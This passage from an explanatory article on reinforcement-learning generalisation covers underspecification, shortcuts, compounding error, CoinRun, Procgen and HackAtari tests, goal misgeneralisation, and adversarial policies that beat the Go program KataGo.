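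One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious (unrelated to the evidence $D$ above). Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and only that difference can be estimated from case counts. The rate is 0.1 a day both when $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$ and when $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But by the model's standard equations, about 1.5 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 30 per cent in the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two versions, but counting early cases more accurately would not.

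For a larger test, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a bigger model already trained on a much larger image collection, and ran its final training 30 times with different seeds and starting values. They tested every copy on ordinary and degraded images.

| Average accuracy (standard deviation, in points) | Ordinary images | Pixelated | Altered contrast |
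| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

Copies that scored almost the same on ordinary images differed by several points on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear relationship between a copy's score on ordinary images and its score on degraded ones, so no one could have picked out the robust copies in advance. The larger model scored much higher on average, and its copies varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

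These models are classifiers, which don't act or gather their own data, so the numbers don't measure the size of the effect in reinforcement learning. The same reasoning still applies, since reward alone gives no basis for choosing between policies that earn the same amount. If anything, more policies can earn the same reward, because each needs to be right only in the situations its own behaviour leads to.

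### Shortcuts

Many of these ties involve a *shortcut*, a cue that predicted the right action in training but doesn't make that action right. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a game level, a policy can ignore the coin and still collect it by running right.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a model comes to depend on a shortcut. In one, the shortcut improves the training score. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information, perhaps from examinations that the photograph didn't show, so ignoring them would have lowered the classifier's score. In the other, a sound solution scores just as well as the shortcut, but training happens to produce the shortcut. In the coin game, for example, running right and heading for the coin earn the same reward.

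Retraining with different seeds can help show whether the training task rewards the shortcut or leaves the choice open. If every copy fails in the same way, the task probably rewards the shortcut. If only some copies fail, the task leaves the choice open. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of variation among versions of BERT, a language model, that differed only in their seeds. All were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to, yet they varied widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which professions are male or female.

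The test isn't conclusive, because training may not choose at random among solutions that perform equally well. D'Amour and colleagues agree with Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 work on shortcuts that details such as the optimisation procedure can make some solutions easier to reach than others. The maze agents of Suau and colleagues fit this description, since training drifted towards ignoring the coloured signal even though remembering it would have earned just as much reward.

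Shortcuts also explain why a policy can fail in an easier situation. Suppose a robot has learned to turn left at a crate that always stood in its way. If the crate is removed, the route is clearer, but the robot has lost its cue to turn. A situation can be hard for the policy because the cues it relies on are missing, even when the task would be easier for a person.

### Compounding error

A single wrong action can be harmless if it leaves the policy somewhere familiar. Often it leads somewhere less familiar, where the next action is more likely to be wrong as well. Suppose that at each step a policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the situations it knows, and that it never finds its way back. The probability that it stays in familiar situations for a whole run of 100 steps is

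$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

So a policy that is 99 per cent reliable at each step makes at least one error in 63 per cent of 100-step runs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this reasoning to calculate an expected loss. If the chance of error is $\epsilon$ per step, the first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the policy never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, which is $H - t + 1$ steps in a run of length $H$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the expected loss is about 37 steps per run.

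When errors are rare, a policy that never recovers from one loses an average of roughly $\epsilon H^2/2$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is the chance of an error at each step and $H$ is the number of steps in the run. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it loses about 5 steps in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A policy that got back on track after one step would lose about 0.1 steps in the shorter run and 0.2 in the longer one.

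The quadratic growth comes from a theorem about imitation learning, though people often quote it as a general law of sequential decisions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered a learner that copies an expert's recorded actions and receives no reward. The learner studies only situations that the expert reached, but then has to act in situations that its own mistakes produce. Their result, as stated in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), is that an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's situations can reduce total reward by up to the order of $\epsilon H^2$.

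The theorem doesn't directly apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because such a policy practises in the situations it reaches itself. Early in training, it makes many mistakes and is rewarded for recovering from them. But a mature policy rarely makes those mistakes, and later updates to the shared weights may erase what it learned about recovering. If a new context then brings the mistakes back, the policy may no longer be able to recover. The 37 per cent calculation describes that case if the chance of error is constant and the policy never recovers.

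Even in imitation, error can grow linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the run. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove this for training with the logarithmic loss, which is already common in practice, when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one set of weights at every step. Their proof bounds the chance that a whole run departs from the expert's, instead of adding up errors step by step. They also confirm that the older quadratic bound is the best possible for the simplest copying method, since a task with only three states attains it. In a simulated walker and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to be comparable across lengths, longer runs did not make the copies worse. The guarantee assumes that the learner's network can represent the expert and that the test takes place in the same environment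 as the demonstrations, so it does not apply in a new one.

Errors can also grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous quantities, such as joint angles, an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the physical system is stable by itself. The instability comes from the feedback loop between the system and the imperfect policy. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10 per cent, 1 millimetre would become about 12 centimetres after 50 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that compounding appears milder when the states and actions are discrete, as in a board game. Exponential growth doesn't occur in every system with continuous actions, and it didn't occur in Foster and colleagues'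 walker.

The most important factor is what Foster and colleagues call $\mu$, the most reward that one wrong action can lose when the expert acts from then on. DAgger, an older method in which the expert labels the situations that the learner gets itself into, has a loss bound proportional to $\mu H$. On a flat floor $\mu$ is small, and learning to recover prevents most of the damage. At the edge of a cliff $\mu$ can be as large as the whole return, and then DAgger's bound is quadratic in $H$ too.

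### What more training contexts would change

If the robot zookeeper trained in enough zoos, it would read more than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, and choosing the map would be right. In the guessing task, a policy that had learned the true label of every possible picture would never need a second guess. Both failures occur because the policy has seen too few samples from a distribution that already includes the test situations. More samples would remove them, though perhaps slowly. If the error rate on new pictures fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training pictures, raising accuracy from 90 to 99.5 per cent would take 400 times as many pictures.

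A quicker approach is to train in a simulator that can generate a new context for every episode. The policy then can't memorise its training zoos, so it loses reward during training when it misreads a map, and peeking starts to increase its reward. Because every episode tests the policy on a new context, the training score becomes a fair estimate of the score on further contexts from the same distribution. A policy with memory could also learn what to do after a wrong guess, because it would keep making wrong guesses in training.

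Adding more contexts of the same kind does not correct a shortcut that works in all of them. A million levels with the coin on the right are no more informative than a thousand. A few levels with the coin elsewhere make the shortcut earn less than the intended behavior, but the correction is weak if those levels are rare. If the shortcut fails in one level in a thousand, it loses only 0.001 of the reward on average. By the arithmetic of the two-action example, training would take a hundred times as long to respond to that gap as to a gap of 0.1.

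Rare situations also have little effect on the average return, even without a shortcut. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 contexts has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 1,000 training contexts. Among 100,000 it will almost certainly appear, about ten times, but will still account for only 0.01 per cent of the average return. Engineers who know about such a condition can make it more common in training than it is in reality. If a simulator holds friction fixed, adding more levels will not produce ice, so somebody has to decide to vary friction. *Domain randomisation* varies a simulator's properties in this way so that the policy must work across a range of them. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that it may work partly because the policy cannot observe some of the world during training, much as in a new context at test time.

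Training in more contexts reduces compounding error only as far as it makes errors rarer. If the policy cannot recover, its chance of leaving familiar situations has to fall from 1 per cent per step to 0.01 per cent for 99 per cent of 100-step runs to stay within them. Practice at recovering is more efficient. If the policy still leaves at 1 per cent of steps but takes only two steps on average to get back, it spends about 2 per cent of its time off course. Contexts that begin with the robot already off balance provide that practice, whereas a larger number of orderly starts may not. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* reports a similar benefit in imitation, where demonstrations that cover the possible situations well avoid compounding error even when the physical system is unstable.

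## Game experiments with new levels and altered rules

Theory explains why a policy may need many training contexts, but not how many. Researchers can measure this in video games, because a program can generate thousands of levels and they can hold some back for testing. They can also change one rule fairly easily and leave the rest of the game alone. Most of the experiments in this section date from 2018 to 2020 and used small networks that learned one task each from scratch. Their scores are now outdated, but later researchers reused the designs and corrected some of the conclusions.

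### Held-out levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a platform game called CoinRun to measure how many training levels a policy needs to handle new ones. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and only the coin gives a reward.

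The researchers fixed the seed numbers to control exactly how many levels each policy practised on. They used PPO to train policies for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Another policy trained on a new level in every episode, about 2 million in all. They tested every policy, without further training, on new levels from the same generator. They ran the experiment with two networks, a simple three-layer design and a deeper one from IMPALA, a DeepMind training system.

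| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels solved | New levels solved | Deeper network, training levels solved | New levels solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 levels, both the simpler and the deeper network solved nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. After training on 4,000, the deeper network solved 96 per cent of new levels and the simpler one 78 per cent. The number of levels a policy needs therefore depends on the network, and it also depends heavily on the task. In randomly generated mazes, the deeper network, with added memory, solved 99 per cent of its 16,000 training mazes but 87 per cent of new ones. With 64,000 training mazes, the gap shrank to about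 one percentage point.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the 16 games of Procgen to check whether CoinRun was unusual. Policies were trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, policies trained on small sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

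In many of the games, the score on the *training* levels also rose once the training set passed a certain size, whereas image classifiers usually do worse on their training examples as the number of examples grows. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, for example, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Both papers attribute the rise to easy levels in the training set, where the policy learns skills that it can use on the harder ones.

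In another Procgen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents in a way closer to how researchers usually train them on old Atari games. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, scores collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. Steady progress through a fixed sequence of levels is therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned to play the game in general.

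Cobbe and colleagues also tested ways to improve scores on new CoinRun levels while keeping the training set at 500 levels. Four standard methods from image classification each raised the score: penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training, covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles, and normalising the signals inside the network. Adding randomness to the actions raised it more than any of these, although the policies with random actions also trained for twice as long. Random actions help a policy that would otherwise repeat a mistake, the weakness that the epistemic POMDP predicts.

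Combining the methods added only a little, so they may all address the same problem. Larger networks also helped in Procgen, where making the deeper network up to four times wider, which multiplies its weights by about sixteen, sped up learning and raised scores on new levels. The simple three-layer network almost completely failed to train.

### A coin in a different place

The obstacles in CoinRun change from level to level, but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a policy that ignores the coin could also solve 98 per cent of new levels.

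In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested for this shortcut by moving the coin. Their trained agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, and it ran competently to the end of the level without going to the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The policy's skills carry over to the new situation, but they serve a goal other than the one its designers intended. ("Goal" is shorthand for what the behaviour brings about. A habit of moving right is enough to produce this result.)

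This result limits what the held-out levels had shown, since adding training levels had closed the gap only for features that the level generator varied. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from the failure in the 100-level experiment. A policy that can't handle a new obstacle stops there, whereas the policy with the wrong goal kept acting skilfully for the rest of the level. Both failures only lose the reward in a game, but the second could be worse in a physical system, because a competent machine can get much further with the wrong task.

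### Physics outside the trained range

New levels and moved coins do not change the game's physics. Packer and colleagues changed the physics in their six control tasks and also tested two methods designed to help policies cope with such changes.

After a warm-up period, EPOpt updates the policy using only the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward. RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts for two episodes in the same environment, so it can infer the friction or the body's weight in the first episode and use that knowledge in the second.

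| Method | Fixed default values | Varied values, within range | Extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C (plain) | 78% | 77% | 64 |
| PPO (plain) | 78% | 71% | 48 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21 |

A2C, an ordinary algorithm with no special method for handling change, had the best extrapolation score. EPOpt improved PPO on the three tasks in which the policy sets a continuous force, nearly doubling the one-legged hopper's success within the trained range. It made PPO worse on the other three tasks. When Packer and colleagues combined EPOpt with A2C, the combination mostly failed to learn even the fixed task.

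RL²'s failure is less informative because it succeeded in only 22 per cent of episodes even under default conditions. It hadn't learned the task, so its low score elsewhere doesn't measure how well a policy with memory can adapt. Packer and colleagues suspected that the type of network was to blame, since plain PPO with the same kind of memory network reached only 27 per cent. Researchers have since returned to the idea under the name in-context reinforcement learning, so the 2018 result mainly shows how hard such policies were to train at the time.

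Performance outside the trained range also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In pole-balancing, A2C succeeded every time within the trained range and still had an extrapolation score of 94, while PPO's extrapolation score on the hopper was 10.

### States that ordinary play never reaches

Filling a single segment was one of several changes Witty and colleagues made to Amidar's starting state. In a larger set of tests, they filled one to four segments, moved the player's starting place, added a segment to the grid, shifted an enemy along its path, or removed up to four of the five enemies.

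Filled segments and new starting places hurt the agent's performance the most. It mostly stood still and often lost the game without crossing a single segment. An easier starting position can therefore cause complete failure rather than slightly worse play.

To check that the altered games were learnable, the researchers trained separate agents in each. The agent trained with filled segments reached 77 per cent of the normal score, and the one trained with random starting places reached 90 per cent, so the difficulty of these games can't explain why the original agent failed in them. The test with fewer enemies is harder to interpret. It looks easier to a person, but even the agent trained on it reached only 14 per cent of the normal score.

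The agent's network also estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates were about right on average in normal play but always too high in the altered positions, so they didn't indicate that the agent was in trouble. However, in the positions where the agent did worst, the activity of the network's last layer was far from anything it had produced in training. A separate monitor might detect that difference even though the policy doesn't use it.

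Witty and colleagues found that starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the agent's score from altered positions. Halving the size of some layers also helped. Training until the normal score stopped improving made the agent slightly worse in unfamiliar positions. These results come from one game and one family of algorithms, and no one ran the same kind of test across many games until several years later.

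### HackAtari

Most tests of generalisation make a task harder or leave its difficulty unclear, so a fall in score is ambiguous. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games, most of them simplifications. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs.

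In Pong, the researchers designed a variation around a suspected shortcut. Two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height closely matches the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found that trained agents used the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. Maps of which parts of the screen affected the agent's decisions had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that tracked the ball properly.

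In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball, the agent's paddle and the scoring stay the same, so the only difference is that the agent can no longer use the opponent's movement as a cue during that time.

Blüml and colleagues tested six agents that play from the screen image: DQN, three algorithms derived from it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. Each agent had trained on one original game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at the Atari's 60 frames a second. In the main tests, the agents played 32 variations of 17 games without further training. Here are the scores for six of the variations, including those of people in a parallel study. Each cell gives the score in the original game, then in the altered one.

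| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
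| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a ten-lane road and scores a point for each crossing. Stopping all the cars makes this trivial, and people doubled their score. DQN fell from 27 crossings in heavy traffic to none, and PPO fell from 31 to about 8. In another variation, "stop all cars edge", PPO made 39 crossings, more than in the original game. Judging by its name, this variation stops the cars at the edge of the road. PPO could therefore still cross in some stationary traffic, and its failure depended on where the cars stood.

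Kangaroo resembles the coin experiment. The player is a mother kangaroo who can earn points by collecting fruit, punching monkeys or reaching her joey. The agents had learned to favour fighting over rescuing the joey. The altered version removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, which made the way to the joey safe. People scored five times as much in this version as in the original. Agents trained with PPO had scored 29 times as much as people in the original, but scored nothing in the altered version.

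Small visual changes can matter as much as changes to the rules, depending on which object they affect. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, recolouring every block red did not lower PPO's score (391 before, 413 after), but recolouring the paddle and ball red cut it to 4. Moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, but PPO's only from 1,406 to 1,158. Blüml and colleagues say people often wouldn't notice a shift of that size.

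The "shortcut" explanation is more convincing for Pong than for some of the other games. In Pong, the researchers removed a cue they already suspected the agents were using, and the scores of five of the six agents collapsed. The explanation is less clear for Boxing, where an agent that loses track of a red player may have relied on a bad cue, or its network may have responded erratically to an image unlike any it had processed. The fall in score doesn't show which cue, if any, the agent was using.

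### Why IMPALA looks both fragile and superhuman

IMPALA lost more than 50 per cent on 10 of the 15 games that people also played, yet its average across the full set of variations stayed above expert human level. The two results use different yardsticks. The first compares an agent with its own earlier performance, after subtracting what random play would score:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

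Here $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play, and "old" and "new" mark the original and altered games. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so PPO falls from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a loss of 85 per cent. IMPALA falls from 29.6 points above random to 26.6, a loss of 10 per cent.

The second measure compares the agent with professional game testers. When the paddle and ball were recoloured, IMPALA's Breakout score fell about 75 per cent, from 303 to 76, still well above the professionals' 30.5. But the professionals' scores come from the original games, and nobody measured how they would do in the altered ones. The average also discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results, which reduces the influence of games where IMPALA scored nothing.

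A policy can therefore have a superhuman average and still fail completely in Kangaroo, Boxing and Frostbite, so anyone planning to use it would need the results for each game. The count of 10 games also has a weakness, because by the published scores it includes Bowling, where IMPALA did worse than random play both before and after the change.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may explain why it held up better than the others. The CoinRun results suggest the reason may be its network instead, since the same design did much better on new levels with the training algorithm unchanged. According to the main text of Blüml and colleagues' paper, only IMPALA used the more complex network, but according to an appendix, PPO also had an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain why IMPALA did better.

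### What the human players had to do

For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited adults online and assigned each one of 15 games. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Average scores improved on 13 of the 15 games, and 11 of those improvements were large. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars constantly chased the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

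The paper gives the number of participants as 134 in one place and 128 in others. According to its appendix, 160 people finished, and the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, leaving 128. The results are therefore probably based on 128 participants.

Ms. Pac-Man is the clearest case of people failing to transfer what they had practised. Their score above random play fell by 37 per cent in the new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired, or may have been used to following a safe route that the new maze didn't have. The agents' scores above random play fell by between 67 and 98 per cent. But one agent, M-DQN, still had a raw score of 1,412 points in the new maze, about twice what people scored.

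The design makes people's improvement look larger, or the contrast sharper, than it otherwise would. Some of the improvement may simply be practice, because the altered game always came last, after at least 25 minutes of play, and no group played the original game throughout. Practice could easily explain the small rises in Pong and Boxing, but it is unlikely to explain the fivefold rise in Kangaroo on its own.

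The players were also beginners. In the original Pong they lost by about 15 points, close to the 21-point loss of random play. DQN and PPO fell to the same level when the opponent became lazy. A person whose score improves from −15 to −12 has adapted without trouble but hasn't shown much skill at Pong.

People could also learn during the test. They had 15 minutes to experiment with the new version, and their scores cover that whole period. The agents could not use one failed crossing to improve the next, because their weights were fixed and their input covered only the last four images, less than a third of a second of play. An example of the study's instruction page for Freeway also includes the sentence "All cars are stopped", so at least some players probably knew what had changed before they began.

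Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and because they expected people to cope, so the "ten of 15" figure can't be used to estimate how often a simplification defeats IMPALA. Some variations outside the 15 helped the agents a great deal. When the flying enemies in the shooting game StarGunner stood still, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106.

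These weaknesses affect the size of the human advantage more than the finding about the agents. To support that finding, the human study only has to show that the altered games are not harder. This is fairly obvious without a study for Freeway with no traffic and Kangaroo with no enemies.

### Prior knowledge and narrow training

People who play Freeway already know that a parked car won't run them over, because they have a lifetime of experience with objects, movement and other games. Each agent began with random weights and saw only one game. The agents practised for about 3,700 times as many frames as a person sees in 15 minutes of practice, but that comparison leaves out what the person learned earlier.

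This is a strong objection to the paper's title, because the experiment compares a broadly experienced learner with a narrowly experienced one and so can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of narrow experience. A footnote limits "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to simplified tasks, a much smaller claim than the title suggests. The objection is weaker against the practical conclusion, because an engineer who trains a policy on one fixed task gets one with narrow experience, regardless of why people do better.

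Training also didn't reward the agents for handling these changes. In 200 million frames of Freeway the cars never stopped, and in Kangaroo the monkeys never disappeared. The game did repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, but this variation made the controls less reliable without changing the rules. The Procgen experiment had already shown that training on a fixed sequence of levels teaches an agent little about anything outside that sequence.

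A fairer test of the learning method would train agents on some variations of a game and evaluate them on others. HackAtari makes this practical because the altered games run about as fast as the originals. Blüml and colleagues trained agents only on the originals, so their results don't show how much training on variations would have helped.

The HackAtari tests also don't show how other kinds of agent would do. The paper describes Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan, but the tests don't include it. Such a model might help in Freeway if it correctly predicted that a stationary car stays where it is, but it might also predict badly because it had learned only from moving traffic. Nor do the scores show how well agents trained on many games, or language models given interactive games they have never seen, would handle a new rule, since both have much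 broader experience to draw on.

Blüml and colleagues tested one way of giving agents some of the knowledge that people have. *Object-centred* agents receive the positions, sizes or outlines of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Colour changes did not hurt several of these agents. One scored 371 in ordinary Breakout and 390 with the paddle and ball recoloured, while ordinary PPO fell from 391 to 4 after the same change. In Pong with the lazy opponent, an agent that saw only the outlines of objects fell from 19 to 12, while PPO fell from 18 to −15. However, the outline agent had trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, which may explain part of its advantage.

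The most robust design was SCoBots, which works from a list of objects and their properties and chooses actions with a decision tree. Its score fell by about 20 per cent overall when measured against expert human scores, the smallest drop of any agent. On 9 of the 15 games, it fell by less than 30 per cent.

Yet every object-centred agent scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies. A list of objects includes the joey's exact position, but it doesn't make reaching the joey more rewarding than punching monkeys. Agents could earn many points during training by punching monkeys, and an agent that had learned to rely on those points could no longer earn them once the monkeys were removed.

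## Go programs facing opponents trained to find unfamiliar positions

The researchers who altered the Atari games chose each change by hand, so they could only find weaknesses they thought to test for. Another method is to train a second program to find situations that the first one handles badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this for Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player, so every position it produced could have come up in an ordinary game.

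In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it.

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by playing against itself (self-play). Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with search. Its developers measure search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move.

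### Training against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a new network, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network, whereas a program in self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the weights, so it needed no more access than anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has.

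The adversary first played early versions of KataGo, saved during KataGo's training, because a beginner learns little about winning if it loses every game to a very strong opponent. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version. In later stages, KataGo used more and more search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, a few enemy stones left inside a territory can stop that territory from counting. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost. On average, KataGo's network estimated that it was 134 points ahead when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without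 search. The adversary lost every game after the researchers gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing early.

They then trained another adversary against the corrected program, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It found a different weakness, which also worked with the passing rule switched off:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
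| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits. The win rates at 1 million and 10 million visits come from 50 games each, so they are uncertain by ten points or more and don't establish a drop between the two. But the attack still works when KataGo searches far more than it would in practice, since 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

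### The encircled group

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, the adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo's network already estimated its chance of winning at more than 90 per cent. At move 20 the adversary began a small square group that looked doomed. KataGo surrounded it with stones that eventually formed a closed ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly built a second wall around the ring.

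The ring now had enemy stones inside and outside it. KataGo had simple ways to save it, and capturing the small group in the middle is usually enough to stop such attacks. According to Wang and colleagues, even a player with a few months' experience might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere until move 189, when the ring could no longer escape, and losing so many stones decided the game. In games like this one, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

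The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about novice level in more than 2,300 games on a public server. As with the Atari agents and the stationary traffic, the difficulty of the situation can't explain KataGo's failure.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on the same server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues say a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, at 100,000 visits.

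The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. It was still using KataGo's network to predict their replies, which helps explain the low win rates. People have applied its strategy to other programs more successfully, beating ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Many programs therefore share the weakness, and it involves a recognisable type of position rather than one lucky sequence of moves against KataGo.

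### More search

To measure how much search helps, Pelrine examined the last position in each of ten lost games where KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with its original search of 1,600 visits, but a correct move in eight with 500,000 visits.

Those games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against opponents using at most 256 visits. The final version had trained against opponents using up to 131,072, and it set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier version's wins. The researchers also took five losing positions from games in which KataGo had used 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

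KataGo's network guides its search, as in AlphaZero, and the network rates the ring as safe. This probably explains why extra visits helped less than you might expect from their number, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from hand-written positions containing such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

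Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the table, the "known attack" existed before the defence, and the "new attack" is an adversary trained against the defended program. Before any defence, the original adversary won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

| Defence | Known attack | New attack, 4,096 visits | New attack, 65,536 visits |
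| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on found positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Training on more found positions, to May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | – | 78% |

Training KataGo on positions from an attack reliably stopped that attack. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that didn't use a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and a new ring attack, which had won 65 per cent of games, to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games and the ring attack won 3 per cent.

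The researchers then trained the 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). It learned to use a larger, oblong ring and won 75 per cent of games. Including all its earlier training, the adversary used only 9 per cent as much computing as the KataGo network it beat.

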